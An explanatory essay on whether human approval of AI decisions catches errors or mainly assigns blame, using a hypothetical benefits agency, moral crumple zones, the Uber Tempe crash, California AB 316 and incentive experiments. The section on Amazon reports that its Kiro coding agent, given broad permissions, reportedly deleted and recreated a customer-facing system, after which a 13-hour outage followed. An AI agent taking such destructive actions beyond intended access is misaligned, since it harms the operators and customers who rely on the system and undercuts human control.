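# How to tell whether human review of AI catches errors or only assigns blame

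## What are the two jobs a human review step can do?

Human review of AI means that a person approves, changes or rejects what an AI system proposes before it takes effect. A radiologist confirms a bleed that software has marked on a head scan, or a caseworker signs off a recommended benefit payment. A programmer allows an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to run a command on a company server. The reviewer is usually called the "human in the loop", and lawmakers have taken up the idea. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. In the United States, human review is fast becoming the default safeguard for AI in government, according to Spatola (2026) in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* traces the same trend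 through state legislatures in 2025 and 2026. Washington State, for example, has passed a law that will require physicians to review certain algorithmic decisions.

The reviewer's purpose is less settled. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list several goals that policymakers and companies attach to oversight: preventing harm, putting ethical priorities into practice, and complying with the law. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, observes that regulators expect the same person to correct the machine and to absorb the responsibility when it errs. But catching a mistake and answering for it are different jobs, and a person can do either without the other. To find out which job a review step does, an auditor can imagine it without the reviewer and ask whether more harm would get through and whether someone else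 would answer for it.

### The benefits agency

A hypothetical benefits agency uses an AI system to recommend whether to grant or refuse each claim. The system makes 10,000 recommendations a month, of which 300 are wrong. Some would refuse people who qualify, and others would pay people who don't. A clerk must approve each recommendation before the agency acts on it.

*Error-catching oversight* is review that lowers the number of harmful errors that get through, compared with having no reviewer. Without the clerk, all 300 wrong recommendations would become decisions every month. The clerk's review catches errors in this sense if the final decisions contain fewer than 300 harmful errors a month. That count has to include mistakes the clerk adds by overturning good recommendations, since overseers can introduce inaccuracies and biases of their own (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping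 an Eye on AI*).

*Blame-allocating oversight* is review that changes who answers, legally or in reputation, when an error gets through. Suppose a claimant can't pay the rent because of a wrong refusal. If no clerk had reviewed the decision, the claimant's lawyer and the local newspaper would hold the agency's director responsible, or perhaps the company that sold the software. If they now blame the clerk, or the director refers them to the clerk, the review step allocates blame. This isn't unfair by definition. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, accept that the human might legitimately bear responsibility where that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. It becomes a problem when the clerk signs the decision but has little of these.

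Four rates describe what happens in the clerk's queue. The *error rate* is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong before anyone reviews them, here 3%. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects, so a clerk who stops 90 of the 300 has a catch rate of 30%. The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. The *approval rate* is the share of all outputs that the reviewer lets through. Agencies tend to quote the approval rate because the software logs it, while calculating the catch rate requires knowing which recommendations were wrong.

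The false rejection rate deserves more attention than it usually gets. Correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones at the agency by about 32 to 1, so a clerk who catches 90 errors but also reverses just 1% of the correct recommendations leaves the agency with slightly more wrong decisions than it would have had without a reviewer. The severity of the errors also matters. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by both the likelihood and the severity of harm, and catching 90 typing errors would not make up for wrongly cutting off one family.

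What the clerk can do with a bad recommendation also matters. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses ideas from the theory of computation to sort review arrangements by how much the person can affect the result. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the machine proceed or stop it. In "endpoint action", the machine hands over at the end and the person's answer becomes the output. In "involved interaction", the two pass work back and forth. The paper's example is a route planner, which might offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or let the driver shape the journey from the start. A clerk with only an "approve" and a "stop" button is doing trivial monitoring. If the clerk stops a wrong refusal, the claimant is left with no decision and benefits only if somebody then decides the claim properly, so an auditor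 has to follow stopped claims to the end.

### Four combinations

Because the two jobs are separate, there are four kinds of review step. The same clerk could hold any of these posts:

| Would more harm get through without the clerk? | Would someone else answer for it? | The clerk's post |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The clerk reads the claimant's file, overturns wrong recommendations, and must defend each signed decision before an appeals panel. |
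| Yes | No | The clerk reads the file and corrects errors, but every decision goes out in the director's name and the director answers for it. |
| No | Yes | The clerk sees a one-line recommendation and has a quota that allows a few seconds per claim. Complaints go to the clerk who signed. |
| No | No | The clerk has the same screen and the same quota but signs nothing. The agency answers for errors exactly as it did before. |

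In Michigan, human review seems to have kept out errors, though many people were still wrongly accused. The state's unemployment agency ran a system, MiDAS, that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them no longer checked, and then began to take their tax refunds and wages, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these fraud findings wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer took part. If the two sets of cases were alike to begin with, and the reviewers let every true finding stand, then reviewers threw out roughly 94 of every 100 false accusations. That estimate is probably too high, because the two figures come from different cases, but they do make the fully automatic version look indefensible.

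Crootof and colleagues give the clearest account of why a review step might shift blame without catching errors. They argue that when the law holds the person on the spot liable, system designers benefit from having someone there, whether or not that person is effective. On their reading, a physician who follows a diagnostic program's wrong suggestion is more likely to face liability than the program's developer, although they call the law here uncertain. Their argument concerns firms' incentives and doesn't establish that any particular hospital or vendor acted on them.

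The yes-or-no answers in the table are a simplification. A clerk who catches three errors in 300 makes the first answer "yes", even though that catch rate is poor, and blame is often split between the clerk, the agency and the vendor. The table is most useful for avoiding the common mistake of inferring one column's answer from the other's. A clerk who takes the blame may still catch errors, and a good catch rate doesn't prove that the clerk's contract is fair.

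Designing a review step to do both jobs may be harder than it looks from the table. Chiodo and colleagues argue that when a person and a machine hand work back and forth more often, it becomes easier to explain how a result came about but harder to say who is responsible for it. They also think these arrangements have the most potential for safety. If they are right, an agency that wants clear responsibility will tend to choose a single signature at the end, where the clerk can do the least. Their argument is theoretical and includes no error counts.

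### Where the distinction comes from

The idea that human review can serve to assign blame owes most to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), a paper from the Data & Society Research Institute on accidents in nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars, and on how the press covered them. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation by taking the moral and legal blame for a failure over which that person had limited control.

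Elish argues that this is more than scapegoating, because the way institutions set up a system can produce it without anyone intending it. For example, under the certification rules Elish describes, an aircraft autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the software has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed.

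Elish also gives a counterexample. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. A technician was at the controls each time, yet the lawsuits were against the manufacturer, and a *New York Times* headline used the phrase "Computer Mistake". Elish notes two differences from the accidents in which operators took the blame: the press took up the story nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault, and the technician had no way of seeing that anything was wrong. A person at the controls therefore does not automatically take the blame, and an auditor has to check whether they would. Elish was writing about public perceptions, mainly American ones, and left legal liability aside. Blame-allocating oversight, as defined above, also includes legal liability and blame that the reviewer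 deserves.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, connects catching errors with assigning blame. Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green finds two flaws in these policies. People cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies require, and by assuming that they can, the policies lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms and shift accountability towards frontline staff. On this account, staff take the blame because they fail to catch errors that the policies made them responsible for catching.

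The point about legitimacy shows a limit of comparing a reviewer with "no reviewer". Suppose the benefits agency was allowed to buy its AI system only because it promised that a clerk would check every claim. The clerk may catch some errors, and so pass the test for error-catching, while claimants are still worse off than when caseworkers decided claims by hand. Whether the review helps is a separate question from whether the agency should use the AI at all. Green is largely concerned with the second question, which is why the article proposes moving from oversight by individuals to oversight by institutions. Green's pessimism about reviewers is also a generalisation across many settings, so it gives an auditor good reason for suspicion but not a catch rate for a particular clerk.

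Crootof and colleagues widened the picture again. They list nine roles that a rulemaker might want a human to fill, and stress that one person often fills several:

- **corrective**: fixing outputs that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the particular case
- **resilience**: taking over, or stopping everything, when the system breaks down
- **justificatory**: giving reasons for a decision
- **dignitary**: treating the person affected as a person
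- **accountability**: giving the law or the public someone to hold responsible
- **stand-in**: showing that somebody has done something about the worry
- **friction**: slowing the machine down
- **"warm body"**: keeping a human in a job
- **interface**: helping people to deal with the system

Corrective and resilience roles aim to catch errors, and friction roles sometimes do too. The accountability role allocates blame, fairly or unfairly. The other five roles need not do either job, though some are still worthwhile. A claimant who has lost an income may want to tell a person what happened and hear a reason for the decision, and an agency can reasonably pay a clerk to listen even if the clerk never changes a decision. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI contributed to it. They also worry that a human face might make a decision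 look more legitimate whether or not the reasons given for it are true.

Deterrence is another legitimate purpose of review, and an auditor can easily miss it. A caseworker who knows that a colleague will read the file may enter the claimant's income more carefully, which gives the AI better data. That lowers the error rate without changing the catch rate. Because a reviewer might prevent errors while catching almost none, the definition of error-catching oversight compares harm with and without the reviewer instead of only counting catches.

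### Purpose, claim and effect

An organisation's purpose for a review step, its description of the step to others, and the step's actual effect can all differ. The director of the benefits agency might create the clerk's post to settle a dispute with the union. The press office might then tell the public that a human checks every decision for accuracy. The lasting effect might be that complaints go to the clerk and no further. Nobody need be lying, since the press office may believe what it says.

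Crootof and colleagues call part of this "faux goals", and their main example is job protection presented as error correction. They object that if accuracy were the real concern, a regulator could demand a better algorithm, and that talk of human judgment draws attention away from that option. They want rulemakers to state which role the human has, because each role requires different powers. A clerk who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who is there to explain decisions needs to understand how the system reached them, but doesn't need the power to change them. One who is there to absorb liability may only need to be present. Crootof and colleagues suspect that designers would be reluctant to admit to that last purpose, so a written statement of purpose is weak evidence in the cases where an auditor most needs it.

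It is better for an audit to measure the effect of human review before considering its purpose. Gaube and colleagues' definition of human oversight measures effectiveness by the reduction of harm. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, likewise asks evaluators to measure how well overseers detect problems and intervene, and warns against only checking that an approval button exists. The auditor then needs to consider the purpose of the review to judge the result. For example, a clerk who catches no errors but gives every refused claimant a proper hearing has failed as a safeguard, but may be doing exactly what the legislature wanted.

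Inspecting the reviewer's working conditions is easier than measuring the effect of the review, but can't replace it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment, and recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection they need. A bad result is close to decisive: a clerk who can't open the claimant's file won't find the missing payslip in it. A good result is much weaker evidence, because the clerk may have the file, an hour to read it and full power to overturn the recommendation, and still agree with the machine.

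## What shows that a review step exists to place blame?

A review step set up in good faith can still catch few errors. Suppose the benefits agency's clerk stops only 15 of the 300 wrong recommendations each month. The director may have believed that a second reviewer would find most of them, or may have wanted little more than a name on every decision. The catch rate is 5% in both cases, so an auditor can't use it to tell which is true.

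The evidence has to come from documents that establish who is liable or accountable for errors, and from what managers did after they learned how few errors the review caught. The most useful evidence would be hard to explain if the agency had only wanted to catch errors.

### How a signature moves a loss

When a claimant sues over a wrong refusal, the benefits agency faces compensation, legal fees and bad headlines. The clerk's signature can help the agency.

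A clerk's signature on an AI decision can shift part of the blame from the agency to the clerk. If staff rules make the signer responsible for the decision, the agency can discipline the clerk and tell a newspaper that an employee made a mistake. If the law forbids fully automated refusals, the agency can use the signed form as proof that a human took part. If the vendor has promised to cover the agency's losses only where a person approved the output, the form also allows the agency to claim that cover.

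None of these effects depends on the clerk having opened the file. For each benefit the agency gets from the signature, an auditor can therefore ask whether the agency would still get it if the clerk had signed without reading. If so, the benefit comes from the signature alone. Some regulators and courts do check whether a real review took place, which makes a signature without one less useful to the agency.

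The legal scholar Marnie Silva Urdaneta, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), makes a similar point about Spanish and French law, that the person who signs may not be the person who had control. Silva Urdaneta proposes that effective control requires four things of the reviewer's position: the relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real chance to contradict it, and the power to intervene. An auditor can record who controls each of these. At the benefits agency, the IT department might decide what appears on the clerk's screen and the director might set the quota, while only the clerk signs. That doesn't automatically make the agency or the vendor liable, because on Silva Urdaneta's account a claimant must still show that the poor oversight caused the harm, and the court must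 determine who controlled the conditions that mattered.

The American foreclosure scandal of 2010, known as "robo-signing", involved no AI, but it showed that a signature can serve its legal purpose without any checking. In many US states, a lender has to go to court to take back a house. Lenders usually proved the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement from someone claiming personal knowledge of the loan records. An employee of GMAC Mortgage testified to signing around 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute over a normal working month, and admitted to not checking their contents. Courts accepted such affidavits for years because most homeowners never contested the case, so nobody questioned the signer.

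Many of these borrowers probably had fallen behind on their payments, so the share of affidavits with a false debt in them may have been small. The review was still not a real check, because the lenders got their judgments whether or not the signer had looked. An auditor could have established this from the signing volume and one honest interview, without knowing the error rate. The signatures satisfied a rule of evidence, but they did little to shift blame away from the companies once the practice became public. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement with the federal government and 49 states worth about $25 billion.

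### What to look for in the paperwork

The table gives hypothetical examples of what an auditor might find, each with an innocent explanation to rule out.

| Where to look | What points to a blame function | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor contracts and indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) | Cover depends on a signature, whether or not the signer had the file or the time to read it. | The vendor can't see how its customers work and wanted a simple condition. |
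| Terms of use | The approver accepts all responsibility for outputs that the approver has no means of checking. | Somebody copied standard wording. |
| Insurance conditions | The insurer requires human approval but never asks what the reviewers catch. | The insurer has no data on catch rates yet. |
| Incident reports | Every report ends with the reviewer's mistake, and every remedy is retraining or dismissal. | The reviewers really were careless. |
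| Managers' reactions | Managers learn of a low catch rate, leave the quota alone and still advertise the review as a safeguard. | The repair is waiting for money, or the missed errors are trivial. |

Contracts, terms of use and insurance conditions are better evidence of the effect of a reviewer's signature than of why anyone wanted it. A clause that makes the reviewer responsible does so even if nobody at the agency read it. But a contract that also guarantees the reviewer access to the file and a minimum time per case looks like an attempt to get real checking.

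Insurance could encourage either real checking or empty sign-offs. Htin describes liability insurers as an emerging regulator of AI risk in the United States, because a firm will adopt a safety measure when it costs less than the premium. By the same reasoning, an insurer that gives a discount for a human signature gives the agency a reason to get signatures as cheaply as possible. The agency would have a reason to pay for checking if the discount depended on a measured catch rate.

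The best evidence of a review step's purpose is how managers respond when they learn that it doesn't work. A director who hasn't seen a catch rate may sincerely believe that the clerk is a good safeguard. Suppose the director learns from a memo in March that the clerk misses 95 of every 100 errors. If the quota, the screen and the press office's claim that "a human checks every decision" are all unchanged in September, the director is keeping the step for some reason other than catching errors. That reason could be blame, but it could also be the union agreement or inertia, so the auditor needs the correspondence as well as the dates. An email from the legal department warning that the agency would be "exposed" without a named approver would be strong evidence that the step exists to place blame.

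### Reports that stop at the operator

Two of the accidents in Elish's study of moral crumple zones show how people explaining a failure can blame the nearest person and look no further. The operators were running a plant in one and flying an aircraft in the other, so neither accident involved an approval step like the clerk's. But the accounts that followed resemble the incident reports an auditor will have to read.

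At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Their mistake was serious, but they had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. No indicator in the control room showed that workers had left other valves in the wrong position two days earlier. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

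Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error. The presidential commission that investigated found systemic problems and made the design of controls for human use one of its central recommendations. But it also wrote in its opening pages that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures", so a reader who stopped there would have blamed the operators.

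The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The pilots needed to push the nose down, but the angle had become so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The pilots also couldn't feel through their own controls what the other was doing. French investigators listed the sensors, the feedback from the system, the training and the crew's responses among the causes. American news outlets led with the pilots' role. In the story that Elish cites, CNN reported only in the second half that Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing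 the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

Both cases suggest that an auditor reading an incident file should look beyond the stated cause and check who has to change something afterwards. If the reviewer has to carry out every remedy, while the screen, the staffing and the time allowed stay the same, the organisation has treated the reviewer as the only problem.

Rules can also decide who is responsible before any accident happens. A decades-old US aviation regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. According to Elish, the courts have consistently upheld this, even though software now does most of the flying. A company's terms of use work the same way when they make the approver responsible for every output.

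### The safety driver in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Of the cases here, this one has the fullest record of what the person could have caught and what the company knew.

Most of the technical record comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When it detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back hard braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do in case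 of a false alarm and to let the driver take over. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. The design therefore relied on Vasquez, who was streaming a video on a phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down.

The NTSB thought an attentive driver would have caught the error, and calculated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Safety drivers could therefore catch errors, and Uber had given them at least three weeks of training for the job, including practice with dummy pedestrians. This counts against the idea that Uber employed safety drivers only to take the blame.

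Uber's supervision of its drivers was much worse. Each car had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the videos, and investigators found no sign that anyone had watched Vasquez's before the crash. Uber still caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. During the same period, it removed the second employee from each car, which let it run more cars. Managers thus had evidence that drivers were not paying attention, but they dealt with it one driver at a time and weakened the safeguard. Uber gave an operational reason for the change, and a wish to run more cars is enough to explain it without any plan to place blame.

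In the criminal courts, blame still fell on the driver. Within days, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. The local county attorney's office, which had worked with Uber before, passed the charging decision to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Polk gave no legal reasoning in the letter and recommended that an expert analyse the video to determine what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

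Uber faced some consequences. It quickly settled with Herzberg's family and took more than ninety test cars off Arizona's roads, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing one. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green calls this ranking inexplicable, since the NTSB itself had explained that people inevitably lose vigilance in such a job. His objection is good as far as public perceptions go, but the NTSB doesn't assign legal fault, and by law nobody can use its reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages. It also sent recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road safety agency and an association of state vehicle officials, all of which could change how companies test such cars.

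After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. It also stopped holding back emergency braking and left Volvo's system switched on. In Uber's simulation, the updated software would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber would have had little reason to pay for these changes if it had wanted only someone to blame. The most plausible reading of Tempe is that Uber created a real safeguard and then neglected it, and that prosecutors held only the driver responsible when it failed.

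### Amazon and "user error"

In early 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that AI coding tools had contributed to outages at Amazon. Some of the report has since been confirmed, and some is still disputed.

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that in December 2025 engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, let the company's coding tool Kiro make changes, and a 13-hour outage followed. Amazon attributes the outage to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and says it affected a single service in one of 39 regions. The company told reporters that Kiro asks for permission by default before acting, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that peer review of the tools' changes was reportedly not mandatory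 at the time. Amazon confirms that it has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones customers use.

The second story concerns Amazon's shopping site, which had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that a senior vice president had told staff that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false, so an auditor shouldn't rely on them. Amazon also says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document had first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a run of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the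 meeting to discuss it. The deletion alone doesn't show whether somebody removed an embarrassing fact or corrected a mistake.

Amazon's explanation includes faults in the organisation's design as well as "user error", a label that sounds as if it stops at the operator and is convenient for a company with its own AI tools to defend. Amazon blames its own access controls for the December outage and says it has added safeguards. It also says its systems let an engineer's error on the shopping site spread more widely than it should have. The new peer review might catch many errors. To decide whether it also places blame, an auditor would need to know how much time the reviewers have and who inside the company is held responsible when a change they approved goes wrong.

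### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A human reviewer's signature may become more valuable to a company that can't blame its software.

The ban is largely preventive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, found no example of a defendant who had won with this defence. Its one example of an attempt is a Canadian case in which an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian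 dollars.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the draft as banning all evidence about the AI, even evidence relevant to causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, or other people's fault. The final text expressly protects all three kinds of evidence, so a defendant may still present evidence of the "comparative fault of any other person or entity".

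A reviewer's signature matters because of this last exception. Suppose a patient sues the maker of a diagnostic program after it misses a bleed on a head scan. The maker can't argue that the program acted on its own, but it can argue that the radiologist who confirmed the scan was careless. If the jury agrees, the maker may end up paying less. Without a radiologist, the maker would have one fewer person to blame. AB 316 could therefore make a human approver more attractive to a company that wants to limit its losses, although the bill's sponsors wanted to stop companies from deflecting blame.

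No court ruling supports that prediction yet, and DLA Piper's *California delivers a new batch of AI-related legislation* (2025) says it is unclear how judges will interpret the ban. The ban may also change little. The law firm Baker Botts thinks the act only makes explicit what courts would probably have decided anyway. A signature also protects a company less when the signer is its own employee, because employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work. Evidence about foreseeability can help the patient too, because a maker that knew radiologists caught few of its program's mistakes would struggle to call the harm unforeseeable.

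The incentive should therefore be strongest between organisations, where a vendor can point to a customer's reviewer. National Law Review's *New California AI Laws Taking Effect in 2026* (2025) advises companies to consider how their agreements divide liability now that the defence is gone, and Baker Botts likewise recommends that contracts allocate responsibility clearly. This is ordinary legal advice, not a sign of bad faith. But an auditor in California can check whether contracts from 2026 onwards depend on a customer's human approval more often than older ones did.

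### The case for a named person

Some people would keep the clerk's signature even if the clerk caught almost no errors. Elish accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, because machines can't answer to society in a way that serves justice. Elish also draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands", an obstacle to accountability in computing. When dozens of people have built, bought and run a system, each can truthfully say that somebody else made the decision. Naming an approver gives an injured person someone to approach first.

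Requiring a named person to sign may also have practical uses. A clerk who must sign has a reason to complain about the quota, and a refusal to sign is hard for a director to ignore. Whether the prospect of blame also makes reviewers check more carefully is a separate empirical question.

These are good arguments for making someone answerable, but not necessarily the clerk. Htin describes social workers who use predictive software in child welfare or housing. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Naming such a worker gives the public someone to blame who can't rewrite the software, extend the time per case or stop using the system. The California committee's case for liability, that it gives people a reason to take care, is strongest for those who can take the important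 precautions.

In the Tempe case, the NTSB criticized the removal of the second employee, the unwatched videos and the disabled braking. Vasquez had no power to make any of these decisions. If a manager had signed off on each one, investigators would have known whom to ask. At the benefits agency, the equivalent person is the director, who sets the quota and chose the software. The clerk's name can stay on the form as a record of who handled the claim.

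## Does making reviewers answerable improve their checking?

People usually take more care when carelessness has consequences for them, and negligence law relies on this. If reviewers respond in the same way, blaming them for errors may also help catch errors. An agency that blames its clerk for wrong decisions would then get a more careful clerk, and an auditor who found a blame clause in the clerk's contract would have a reason to expect good checking. This argument holds under some conditions, and a simple model of the clerk's choice helps to find them.

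### What the clerk gains by looking

Suppose for the moment that the clerk thinks only of personal costs. Reading a claimant's file is then worthwhile if:

*chance of an error × added chance of catching it by looking × penalty for missing it > cost of looking*

At the benefits agency, 3% of the recommendations are wrong. Suppose that a glance at the screen catches none of these errors, that reading the file catches half, and that the clerk minds the ten minutes of reading as much as losing $6. Reading is worthwhile for the clerk if 0.03 × 0.5 × the penalty for a missed error is more than $6, so the penalty has to exceed $400. A clerk who expects to lose $100 for each missed error will rubber-stamp, meaning approve without examining the case enough to find an error. Raising the expected loss to $1,000 would make the clerk read every file, so in this range more blame does lead to more checking.

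Real clerks don't work this out in dollars, and many read files because they care what happens to the claimants. The model is still useful for showing what can stop a penalty from working.

| Situation at the agency | Penalty per missed error needed to make reading worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 3% of recommendations are wrong, and every missed error comes to light | $400 |
| Only one missed error in ten comes to light | $4,000 |
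| One in ten comes to light, and the AI's error rate falls to 0.3% | $40,000 |
| As in the first row, but managers penalise the delay by the equivalent of $12 a file | $1,200 |
| As in the first row, but a clerk who can show that they read the file goes unpunished | $200 |
| The clerk can't reject anything, or the file wouldn't reveal the error | No penalty is large enough |

Better AI makes the problem worse. For many clerks $40,000 is about a year's pay, and most employers can impose no penalty worse than dismissal. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of this for bonuses in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, assuming a rational reviewer who knows how often the AI errs. If the employer pays a fixed sum for each correct output, the expected pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. More elaborate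 pay rules that depend only on accuracy may slow this growth but can't stop it.

Their remedy is for the employer to deliberately show the reviewer wrong outputs in a small share of cases and pay a bonus for each one corrected. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants and no longer on how many the AI makes. Planting errors also works with penalties. In the $40,000 case, planting errors in 2% of the queue and checking whether the clerk caught each one would lower the necessary penalty to about $600, if the clerk paid the same penalty for missing a planted error as for missing a real one.

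Penalties don't give reviewers more time. Reading 10,000 files a month at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, the work of roughly ten full-time clerks. A single clerk who fears blame may choose more carefully which files to open, but will still leave most of them unread. Managers can also discourage checking without meaning to. Spatola describes workplaces where productivity targets and approval from management make it rational to accept what the system proposes.

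The $200 row assumes that the agency penalizes every missed error, whether or not the clerk read the file. Reading then protects the clerk only in the half of cases where it reveals the mistake. If the agency instead excuses clerks who read the file and still missed the error, reading protects them every time, so a smaller penalty is enough. But the agency then has to know who really read the file, or clerks will learn to open it, wait and close it without reading.

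### Experiments with people who had to answer for their decisions

The best-known experiment on this question supports the objection. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) studied automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. They had people fly simulated flights on a computer and required them to justify their strategies and results. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that greater accountability made people less likely to miss problems the automation had not flagged or to follow its wrong instructions, and that it improved overall task performance.

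*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, found that imposing accountability made no significant difference among professional pilots of computerised aircraft, who flew scenarios with similar opportunities for error. Pilots are already responsible for their own and their passengers' lives at work, so having to explain themselves to an experimenter may have added little to their sense of accountability. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this comparison was made after the fact, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

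How often the machine errs seems to matter, as the model predicts. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the experimenters had made accountable. Someone who expects two wrong answers in every five has much more reason to check than the clerk, who expects three in a hundred.

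Giving people a duty to check made little difference in another set of simulated flights. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka told some students that they *could* verify the aid's instructions and others that they *must*. Students told they could verify followed an average of 3.8 out of six wrong instructions, and students told they must followed 3.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. The students who had to verify faced no particular consequence if they didn't. In a separate experiment in the same report, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors.

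Money gives a cleaner test of incentives than blame does. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, first model when a rational person would accept an AI's answer instead of finding their own. The person accepts unless their own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than λ/(γ + β), where λ is the cost of the effort, γ the reward for a right answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. If the effort costs 2 cents and the reward and penalty total 10 cents, the person will defer even when their own judgment would be almost 20 percentage points more accurate. A larger penalty lowers this threshold, which again favours the objection.

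They then paid 180 people to identify objects in distorted photographs, with AI suggestions and a five-minute limit. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence for every correct answer, plus 3 more if they chose to solve the item themselves. The third also earned 3 pence for every correct answer, plus 6 more if they solved the item themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

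| Group | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus for solving any item | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses made people far more independent, but accuracy hardly changed, and with the general bonus it fell. In that group, people chose to "solve" an item and then gave the AI's own answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Some of them must have reached the same answer on their own, but others wrote that they did it for the money. The targeted bonus worked best on the items where people tend to outperform the AI, raising accuracy there from 50% to 57%. An agency that rewards clerks for looking independent should expect more overrides and more notes on the file, but not necessarily fewer errors.

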